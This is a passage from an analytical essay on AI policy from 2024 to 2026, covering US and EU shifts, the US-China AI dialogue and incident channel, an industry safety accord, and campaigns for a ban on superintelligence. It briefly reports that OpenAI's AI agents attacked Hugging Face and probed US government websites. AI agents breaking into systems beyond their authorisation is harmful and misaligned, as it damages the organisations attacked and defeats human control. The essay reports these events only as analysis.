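On 23 July 2025 the White House published its main AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). In the plan's opening quotation, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes the plan as aiming for supremacy in a race with China. The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, so diplomacy was still part of the strategy, but mainly as a way to win the race.

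Europe's change was slower and narrower. The European Commission proposed a delay to parts of the AI Act in November 2025, and the resulting law took effect on 27 July 2026. Social Europe reports that the law simplifies the Act and postpones several obligations for "high-risk" systems. In the Act, "high-risk" mostly refers to uses such as hiring, policing and border control. Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025. So although the delay is good evidence that the EU wanted to lighten the burden on business, it is only weak evidence that the EU had stopped worrying about frontier AI.

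### Which explanations fit the dates?

The table shows the timing test for two popular explanations: the American election of 5 November 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 alarmed Americans because it performed nearly as well as the best American models and was much cheaper.

| Change | Date | Could the election explain it? | Could DeepSeek? |
|---|---|---|---|
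| "Safety" disappears from the next summit's title | By 21 May 2024 | No | No |
| California's governor vetoes an AI safety bill | 29 September 2024 | No | No |
| Trump cancels Biden's executive order | 20 January 2025 | Yes | No |
| Draft Paris statement omits frontier AI | By 7 February 2025 | Possibly | Possibly |
| Vance's speech and the two refusals to sign | 11 February 2025 | Yes for America, possibly for Britain | Possibly |
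| Britain renames its institute | 14 February 2025 | Possibly | Possibly |
| America renames its institute | 3 June 2025 | Yes | Possibly |
| American AI Action Plan | 23 July 2025 | Yes | Possibly |
| European delay takes effect | 27 July 2026 | Possibly | Possibly |

The election best explains the change in American policy. The Republican Party's platform promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump repealed it on his first day in office. DeepSeek released R1 that same day, so R1 can't have caused the repeal.

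DeepSeek may still have made the new policy more popular or more hostile to China. The Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open Forward Looking AI Agenda* (2025), an opinion piece, notes that the company was in the headlines when Vance spoke. He warned his audience about cheap technology from authoritarian countries, but his examples were security cameras and 5G equipment, so the timing and the warning are at most weak evidence that DeepSeek had either effect.

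The Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Hinton and Bengio supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it after large technology companies opposed it, Social Europe reports. He said he objected because the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and some independent researchers also opposed it. The veto is therefore consistent with industry influence but doesn't prove it. A year later Newsom signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, so the warnings still had some influence even in California.

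Lobbying is harder to date than an election, because companies also lobbied in 2023. But governments mostly asked them for voluntary promises that year, while SB 1047 and the AI Act could have cost them money, which gave them a stronger reason to object. This fits the earlier prediction that opposition grows as governments move from words to binding commitments. Some businesses also welcomed the result. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's remarks a "much-needed paradigm shift". His approval shows what the Chamber wanted, but it doesn't show that the Chamber persuaded Vance, who had attacked big companies in the same speech.

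Europeans were already worried about growth before the American election. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind and that its technology rules were part of the problem. In Paris, Macron favoured cutting red tape while defending the rules needed to make AI trustworthy, according to DW. American pressure may have sped up the EU's decision to delay, but European leaders had their own reasons for it. The Commission also argued that companies couldn't comply on time because the technical standards weren't ready.

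The lack of a visible disaster, which some people blame for the change, can't explain it by itself, because no disaster had happened before Bletchley either. But ChatGPT had surprised officials in 2023, and a warning probably becomes less persuasive with each year that passes without a disaster. Haas's theory predicts something like this, since officials need experts most when they are unsure of their country's interests. By 2025 many officials had decided that their country needed to build AI faster.

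### Did the public change its mind?

Americans were about as worried after the change in policy as before it. Pew Research Center regularly asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said they were more concerned was 52 per cent in 2023, 51 per cent in August 2024 and 50 per cent in June 2025. Between the last two surveys, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Trump took office, Vance spoke in Paris and both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names, but the share fell by only one point, which could easily be chance.

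The Ipsos surveys found people around the world slightly more optimistic about AI in 2025 than in 2024. But in Social Europe's eleven-country survey, which ran during those two years, a majority in every country wanted an independent authority to oversee generative AI. Support ranged from about 60 per cent in Italy and South Korea to over 80 per cent in Britain. A single survey can't show a trend, but these majorities wanted oversight while governments were becoming less keen on it.

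The change is especially hard to attribute to voters in Britain. Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. By February 2025 the new government had renamed the institute and refused to sign the Paris statement, but it had not introduced a bill. Probably few people voted Labour because of its promise to regulate, which may be why ministers could put it off so easily.

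The White House received more than 10,000 public comments on its AI Action Plan, according to R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. However, it had asked which policies would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and avoid burdensome requirements, so anyone who wanted slower development would have had to reject the premise of the question.

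Policy therefore seems to have changed without a matching change in public opinion. The public could still have played a part, because the polls don't measure how much AI mattered to voters compared with other issues. If it mattered less to them after the excitement of 2023, politicians would have had less to fear from ignoring a worried majority. That would help explain why nobody stopped the change in policy, but not why politicians wanted it.

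### Abandoned, or moved under another name?

Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, argues that the US institute's new name marked a move away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and competition. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly saw the British government "pivoting away from 'safety'" (UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*).

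Others think governments kept the important work and gave it a name that politicians on the right could support. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* describes the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission, even though MacKenzie wrote it for a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) welcomes the plan's section on testing frontier models, in which officials accept that the most powerful systems may soon pose "novel national security risks". The plan calls for CAISI to work with developers on those tests, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

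The second view is largely right about testing for misuse. Weapons and cyberattacks had been among the main concerns at Bletchley, and the British institute was still assessing unreleased models in 2026, when it examined Claude Mythos. Work on bias and discrimination fared worse. Kyle said other parts of his department dealt with it, but Lutnick gave no such assurance.

The two governments differed on loss of control, the danger that worries many of the scientists most. In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), ministers cited Bengio's International AI Safety Report and told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves". An expert report was still influencing official wording ten days after the renaming. Lutnick's list of demonstrable risks left out loss of control. Limiting the list to "demonstrable" risks also makes loss of control harder to add, since it may not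 be demonstrated until it causes an accident.

The change did more damage to international cooperation than to testing. In Seoul, leaders had wanted the institutes to form a network, exchange information about models and perhaps develop tests together. The US Department of Commerce gave CAISI extra tasks, including guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensuring American dominance of international standards. Kyle promised to share British research with allies and called on "the democratic world" to keep its lead in AI.

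Allies can cooperate in the name of security at least as easily as safety, but rivals will find it harder. CAISI's duties include checking adversaries' models for back doors, and the Action Plan also directs it to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, according to Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*. Chinese officials would have little reason to see such an institute as a neutral partner, although by November 2026 Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange testing methods.

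## Warnings, voters and the US-China talks in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the American government had been treating AI mainly as a race for about eighteen months. Several events over the next five months might have changed its approach. Employees and heads of AI companies called for slower AI development, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, polls found that large majorities were worried about AI, and Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress. In the same period, the United States and China set up an AI dialogue, agreed on a channel for emergencies and promised "joint guardrails". These pressures are an obvious explanation for the agreements, but other explanations are possible.

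### What had happened by June

Some cooperation that looks like a response to the warnings began before them. Trump visited Beijing in May. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The White House had announced Xi's autumn visit to Washington two days earlier, in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026).

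The May talks produced very little else on AI. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* discussed the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for dialogue. Four months later, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the two leaders had discussed guardrails in Beijing but signed nothing.

American domestic policy had begun to change too. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), he was "seemingly" reacting to the cybersecurity risks of the newest models. Anthropic was still restricting Claude Mythos to selected partners. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step. The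 administration was therefore worried about at least one kind of dangerous AI before the main warnings of 2026, but not enough to impose requirements on the companies.

### The warnings of July to September

In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everybody. He reportedly left before his shares in the company had vested, so it would be hard to accuse him of using the warning to promote its business.

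On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with three proposals. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate on the pace of development, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first proposal. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right.

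In 2023 Amodei and Altman signed a one-sentence statement that required nothing of them. Now they were offering to give outsiders access and talking about a slower pace, which could cost them a lot of money. But Vance's objection in Paris still has some merit, because the leading companies lose less than their competitors if everyone slows down.

By 14 September Trump had rejected guardrails, saying that the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president. Beijing also rejected a slowdown. Trump claimed that China was at least a year behind, and if he was right, a joint slowdown would have preserved the American lead. Beijing could easily see such a proposal as containment, since the US was already restricting China's access to chips. When Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers on 23 September, the day Xi landed near Washington, neither of the two governments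 they most needed to persuade had accepted their main request.

### What Washington and Beijing announced

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during Xi's visit. Biden's officials had already held an AI dialogue with China in Geneva in May 2024, although Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called the talks during Xi's visit the two countries' first. The White House published the results late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own version the next day.

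The American and Chinese texts are very similar. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them side by side. Both governments announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. The Americans expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese expected it "in November 2026". The Americans wrote "super intelligence" throughout and the Chinese wrote "AI", even though the White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. Since the governments described even an agreement about a name differently, it is probably wise to wait for a joint text before relying on their larger claims.

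A hotline can work only if both sides know when to use it. Berkowitz reported that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would have to tell the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. The researcher Christopher LaRoche said in the same article that the channel might still be useful because, if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, neither government would have an obvious way to assure the other that it hadn't ordered an attack.

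AI was a small part of the summit. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces much of the White House announcement, in which fentanyl, two giant pandas, tariffs and coal all come before AI. CBS News reported that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Trump had not accepted a slowdown. He told reporters on the last day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that, while it was ahead, he didn't want to open up its technology to China.

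### The White House accord

Three days later, on 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. The companies promised four layers of control:

- technical controls during training and use, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems
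- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members to oversee all this

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, began the discussions and circulated language that ended up in the accord, according to a Semafor report that Franzen (2026) cites in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. This makes it less clear that the accord resulted from Amodei's essay, which had asked for outside evaluators seventeen days earlier. The accord contains a weaker version of Amodei's first proposal and leaves out the other two. The companies agreed to meet and set safety standards together, but they said nothing about the pace of development or other countries.

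Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". It created no new legal requirements. The government will not appoint the auditors, and the companies did not agree on a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a lenient auditor. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law later. That statement could help a future legislator, although companies often find it easier to support a law in principle than a particular bill.

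On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead. According to Crowell & Moring, it will consult companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others, and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

### What the election showed about AI

On 3 November the Democrats won control of the House and the Senate. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from the Republicans, Franzen reports. These gains mostly had little to do with AI. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, most voters named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). About four in ten said they wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump. CBS News (2026)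 also cites the cost of living, tariffs, immigration and the war in Iran as reasons the Democrats won.

Data centres were the AI issue that voters noticed most. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters called them a major factor in their vote, and that large majorities opposed having one built in their community. That is far more than the 6 per cent who had ranked AI among their top two issues in Jain's survey in early summer, but the two figures measure different things, because a voter can call several issues major factors and still decide on another one. CBS News also says data centres were not the most crucial issue.

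Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but this doesn't show that the issue changed anyone's vote. Suppose that 52 of 100 voters choose the Democrats for economic reasons, and 45 of those 52 happen to oppose data centres. The other 48 vote Republican, and 30 of them also oppose data centres. Sixty per cent of all opponents (45 out of 75) will then have voted Democratic, although the issue changed no votes. Real Republicans behaved somewhat like this. Most of them didn't want a data centre nearby, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

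Some contests give better evidence. Democrats who took hard lines on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where many are being built, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Ohio's Senate race, CBS News' exit poll (2026) found that people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, who won. Voters also passed local measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, according to Huddleston and Gardner's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). These measures are the clearest evidence, because people were voting on data centres specifically rather than on a candidate with many other policies. Huddleston and Gardner, who write for the libertarian Cato Institute, doubt that AI in general decided many votes.

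None of these headline results concerns international rules. Someone who votes against a data centre would presumably oppose it even if it ran a perfectly safe model. People who fear losing their jobs to AI don't necessarily favour a particular foreign policy either, since a hotline to Beijing wouldn't protect those jobs. The election was therefore good evidence that AI had become a political issue, but very weak evidence that Americans had voted for an agreement with China.

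### Chips, a summit and "joint guardrails"

Trump's tone softened after the election, and he said "I don't mind guardrails". Bessent had said that in the next round of talks he wanted the two countries to exchange testing methods and share ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The principle on military AI that emerged from Shenzhen was therefore on the American agenda before the leaders met. It also had a precedent in Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

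On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions. China could already buy only less advanced chips, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The new rules limited those rentals, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

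Xi nevertheless welcomed Trump at the airport with a hug, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking office in 2013. In *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times), the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues that China needed to stop the "spiral" of export controls and saw Trump as its best hope. Rubio and Bessent, whose departments had helped draft the latest restrictions, sat beside Trump as he called Xi a friend.

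Accounts of what the leaders agreed about AI differ:

- The Chinese government reported a pledge of greater cooperation on AI.
- Bessent reported that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved.
- BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement to establish minimum guardrails, and adds that the two men discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant.
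- On 20 November Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us".

Trump's was the most surprising, because he had spent two months rejecting guardrails and had just told the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed "globalist" regulation. He may see no contradiction, since he prefers a deal with one powerful leader to a rule made by many governments. But he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The military principle was just as vague a week later. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how it would work. To follow it, commanders would need to know whether "major military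 operation" includes a cyberattack, and whether a human who approves a thousand targets in an hour counts as involved.

| Result in 2026 | Level on the outcome ladder | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (agreed in May, set up in September) | New institution | Any duty to reach a decision |
| Incident channel (25 September) | New institution, at least on paper | A definition of an incident |
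| White House accord (29 September) | Voluntary promises by companies, with no foreign party | Legal force and a common auditor |
| Exchange of testing methods (November) | Agenda | A commitment to test anything |
| Humans in military decisions (19 November) | Official wording | A joint text and a way to check |
| "Joint guardrails" (20 November) | Agenda | Any content |

The chip restrictions that the United States imposed on China were the only clearly binding measure of those weeks. In 2024, scientists at the Venice dialogue had asked governments to keep safety cooperation separate from competition. Bessent more or less claimed to be doing this when he said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Chinese officials will probably find the separation harder to believe, because they are being asked to share safety methods with a government that wants to keep their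 industry behind.

### Which causes survive the checks?

The US and Chinese governments agreed to talk in May, before the best-known insider warnings of 2026: the employees' letter, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Those warnings therefore can't have contributed to the decision, though earlier ones might have.

The incident channel is a better candidate. Bessent concentrated on it in meetings with Chinese officials on the weekend of 19 and 20 September, Berkowitz reports, a week after Amodei's essay. However, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and that was public knowledge too. (OpenAI didn't disclose that its agents had probed American government websites until late September, so those break-ins can explain Bessent's work only if officials heard about them early.)

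The agreement's content suggests that the incidents influenced it more than the warnings did. A channel for incidents directly addresses attacks like the one in July, while the agreement contained at most a small part of Amodei's third proposal, global cooperation. The warnings may still have helped by persuading officials that the July attack was the first of many rather than a freak accident, but no public document or testimony from Bessent's department shows that they did.

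The September agreement came before the November election, so the vote can't have caused it. Trump is also unlikely to have made the agreement to reassure voters beforehand, since he mocked the warnings about AI, promised not to slow its development and listed the hotline after the pandas.

The election did come early enough to explain the "joint guardrails", which Trump announced seventeen days after a heavy defeat and which KJZZ calls a new move from him. Yet in the same appearance he said he would keep pushing for data centres, the one AI policy that voters had clearly punished. He told communities to make the companies pay and threatened penalties for companies that built abroad instead. If the guardrails were a response to voters' views on AI, they addressed a subject that barely featured in the exit polls, while he refused to change course on data centres, which did feature in them.

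The defeat may have mattered because Trump "desperately needed a win" after the midterms, as the political scientist James Chen says in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. An announcement about AI with China's president looks like one. On this account, Trump would have been just as keen to announce something if the Republicans had lost over food prices, so voters would have influenced when he wanted a success abroad but not what it was about.

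Several other causes fit the dates. The trade truce was due to expire in November until the leaders extended it to 10 January 2027, and both sides wanted to protect it. The leaders had also planned four meetings for the year and needed results from each. In the United States, a growing number of technology outages had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director and given him a more immediate reason than any essay to say that AI might be "too super". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests in The Straits Times that Trump felt free to approve the talks because he was confident America was ahead. If so, confidence in America's lead, which is usually used to justify racing, also made some cooperation possible.

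Pressure from voters is a poor explanation for why China's government accepted the same dialogue and channel. In public, Xi also took the warnings more seriously than Trump did. In September, Trump dismissed fears that AI threatened humanity while Xi stressed human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Two leaders with opposite views of the danger and very different publics both accepted the agreement, which suggests that it demanded little of either.

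In the autumn polls, Americans' clearest demand was for mandatory safety standards at home, which would have cost powerful companies money. Instead they got a voluntary accord that one of those companies had helped to write. The hotline, which almost no pollster had asked about, cost the companies nothing and met no organised opposition. This is roughly what Jacobs and Page's work predicts. Another explanation is that Trump dislikes regulation and likes summits. The evidence from 2026 can't separate the two explanations, since both predict the same result.

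The most plausible account is that trade and personal diplomacy led to the meetings, and that the rogue agents gave officials something specific to agree on there. The insiders' warnings probably made AI more prominent at those meetings. Public opinion seems to have had the smallest effect, at least internationally.

The election could matter more from January, when the new Congress takes office, and it may not help cooperation. William Yang of the International Crisis Group says in The Straits Times that Democrats are signalling they will press for strict controls on advanced chips. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, thinks Trump now has less room to deliver what he promises China. The Democrats who won are more worried about AI than Trump is, but many of them are more willing to restrict China's access to it. Beijing has already threatened to retaliate against the current restrictions.

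## Campaigns aimed at officials and campaigns aimed at the public

Campaigners who want international limits on AI disagree about whom to persuade first. Some brief legislators in private, one at a time. Others collect signatures, hold protests, write popular books or spend money on elections, hoping that politicians will follow the voters. Private briefings have cost little, at least in Britain, but neither approach has yet produced an international agreement.

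### Briefing British lawmakers

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI so capable that people could no longer control it. It began with no contacts in the British Parliament. It wrote to legislators, met those who replied, explained the risk of extinction and asked them to sign a statement. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Politicians attended 126, and only staff attended the rest.

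lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* that 125 politicians had signed by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster (about one in fifteen members of the two Houses) and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Among politicians who did not already support the campaign, nearly half signed after a meeting. About three employees did this work over sixteen months, or about four person-years, which would cost a few hundred thousand pounds at ordinary British salaries.

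The statement calls for less than ControlAI wants. It calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which Labour had promised before the 2024 election, so a Labour MP could sign it without departing from party policy. Signing still took some courage, because the statement opens with the risk of extinction. García Martínez recalls that MPs and their staff advised early on that nobody would sign a statement containing that word.

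lgonza and a co-writer compared the campaign with eight other British ones and judged it among the fastest. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, took about five and a half years to win over 246 parliamentarians. However, both writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, as they disclose, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They also start the clock in December 2024, three months after the first briefings García Martínez describes.

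García Martínez says support spread faster once 40 or 50 politicians had signed, because they began introducing colleagues. The published totals don't show this faster growth continuing. ControlAI gained roughly seven or eight signatures a month until it passed 100 around December 2025, then about five a month until May. Growth may have slowed because the politicians who were easiest to persuade signed first.

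### From signatures to a bill

ControlAI's supporters soon raised the subject in Parliament. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, a peer urged the government to champion an international agreement prohibiting superintelligence (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026)). In February, Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign in the Lords, asked ministers when superintelligence might arrive. Lord Leong, replying for the government, said it would legislate "where necessary" and without stifling innovation (Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026)).

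In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones later proposed a similar power. The government rejected the idea, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

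On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, that would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain. Offenders could face large fines or prison, and ministers would have a duty to seek a global ban. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government refused to support the bill but was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks.

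Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill. They also asked him to pursue an international agreement in 2027, while Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that ControlAI published the letter. Fewer parliamentarians signed it than had signed the milder statement, which is consistent with support shrinking as requests become more demanding.

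On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to reach an agreement on AI in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* calls the proposed agreement a "Manchester Compact" and lists four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that benefits the public. Burnham's proposal is the best candidate for an example of the campaign influencing foreign policy, because he chose the forum the letter had recommended eleven weeks earlier.

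But the compact would not ban anything, and Burnham had more recent reasons to propose it. His office mentions conversations with the AI Security Institute, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, but not ControlAI. He also thought AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. He called AI's rise in prominence since he took office in July "unbelievable", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. ControlAI says it briefed the prime minister's office, but it had done so by May, while Keir Starmer was still in office. If officials had drafted a G20 plan for AI before September, the letter could not have been its source.

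ControlAI also had much less access to ministers than AI companies did. lgonza counted 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Meetings don't prove influence, and ControlAI concentrated on ordinary MPs and peers. But ministers negotiate Britain's treaties, so most of the people ControlAI briefed could only put pressure on them.

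### The same method abroad

By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries, according to the *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). One employee in Canada met about 100 of them in nine months. The group says its work led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. Its founder testified at them, which shows that the group was involved but not that it caused them.

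In the United States, ControlAI's staff met 18 members of Congress and aides from more than 90 offices. Miotti says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group gave a draft bill to offices in both parties. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill includes the ban ControlAI wants, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. But Miotti's draft was meant to leave other AI development alone, so the bill's wider pause can't be attributed to it. Both chambers' versions were still in committee after the November election, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026).

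### Statements, protests, books and films

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute followed its pause letter with a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. A volunteer's lobbying handout, *cheat sheet*, puts the total at more than 136,000 signatures, over four times as many as the pause letter's.

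British MPs began calling for a prohibition in December 2025, two months after the statement appeared. But ControlAI was briefing them throughout that period, so it is hard to say which campaign persuaded them. Getting many signatures also depends on publicity. A petition that Woolley started on the British Parliament's website also asks for a global ban, and it had 63 signatures at one count.

PauseAI, a network of volunteers, holds street protests, including one outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. Its members also lobby legislators. That summer they emailed their MPs, and 60 parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its safety promises by releasing a model without details of its safety tests. This shows that a small group of constituents can get politicians to sign a letter, though the signatories were addressing a company and did not ask for a treaty.

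Books and films reach more people, but their effects are harder to identify. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller in 2025, and the survey at the Harvard event about it suggests that its argument mostly changes the views of people new to the subject. Campaigners also use popular works to get politicians' attention. PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* describes the group's screening at Westminster.

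ControlAI also helps members of the public write to their representatives, so its own records allow a rough comparison of the two approaches. lgonza reports that ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, which the group estimates led directly to 5 to 10 of the 125 signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature. Meetings produced about one signature for every two politicians met who were not already supporters.

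This comparison probably understates the effect of the emails somewhat. García Martínez thinks they made the problem more salient to MPs, which may have made meetings easier to get and colleagues easier to persuade. If an MP receives forty emails about superintelligence, then agrees to a briefing and signs, the signature will be attributed to the briefing even though the emails may have contributed.

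### Money in the American election

Two networks of super PACs campaigned for opposing AI policies in the 2026 midterms. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Public First, which Anthropic helped fund, supported stricter rules. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light federal regulation. NDTV Profit reports both networks' results.

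| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races not yet called |

Leading the Future's higher success rate doesn't show that it had more influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. A group that backed 48 candidates who each had a 95 per cent chance of winning could expect about 46 of them to win even if its spending had no effect. If Public First's 17 races had all been coin tosses, at least ten of its candidates would have won almost a third of the time without its help. To measure influence, researchers would need to know how the same candidates would have done without the spending.

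November's results are especially weak evidence because both networks had largely stopped backing candidates directly in the general election, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). The networks had campaigned hardest in the primaries. In June, for example, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, ran for a Democratic nomination in Manhattan. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

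Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not choose an opponent of regulation. The attack may still have worked as a warning, since any legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI law now knows that doing so could attract millions of dollars in opposition. The attack also hurt Leading the Future. After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation, and NDTV Profit says the defeat mobilised supporters of AI safety.

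Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he later supported state AI regulations that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Such politicians may still be useful to the network if they are willing to talk to it. Leading the Future can succeed by weakening or delaying a bill, while Public First needs to pass one, which takes majorities in both chambers, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and a president willing to sign.

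Neither network campaigned mainly on international agreements. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, one of Public First's top beneficiaries, promised to regulate chatbots and require transparency from AI companies. Her election could help pass American standards that other countries later copy, but a foreign government could learn little from it about whether the United States would sign a treaty.

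### Three disarmament campaigns

Earlier campaigners also had to choose between insiders and the public when they tried to limit weapons.

| Campaign | Main method | Result | Who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze, early 1980s | Rallies and local votes in the United States | A non-binding resolution in the House, May 1983 | President Ronald Reagan and the Senate |
| Landmine ban, 1992–1997 | Campaign groups working with friendly governments | A binding treaty that 122 countries signed in December 1997 | The United States, Russia and China |
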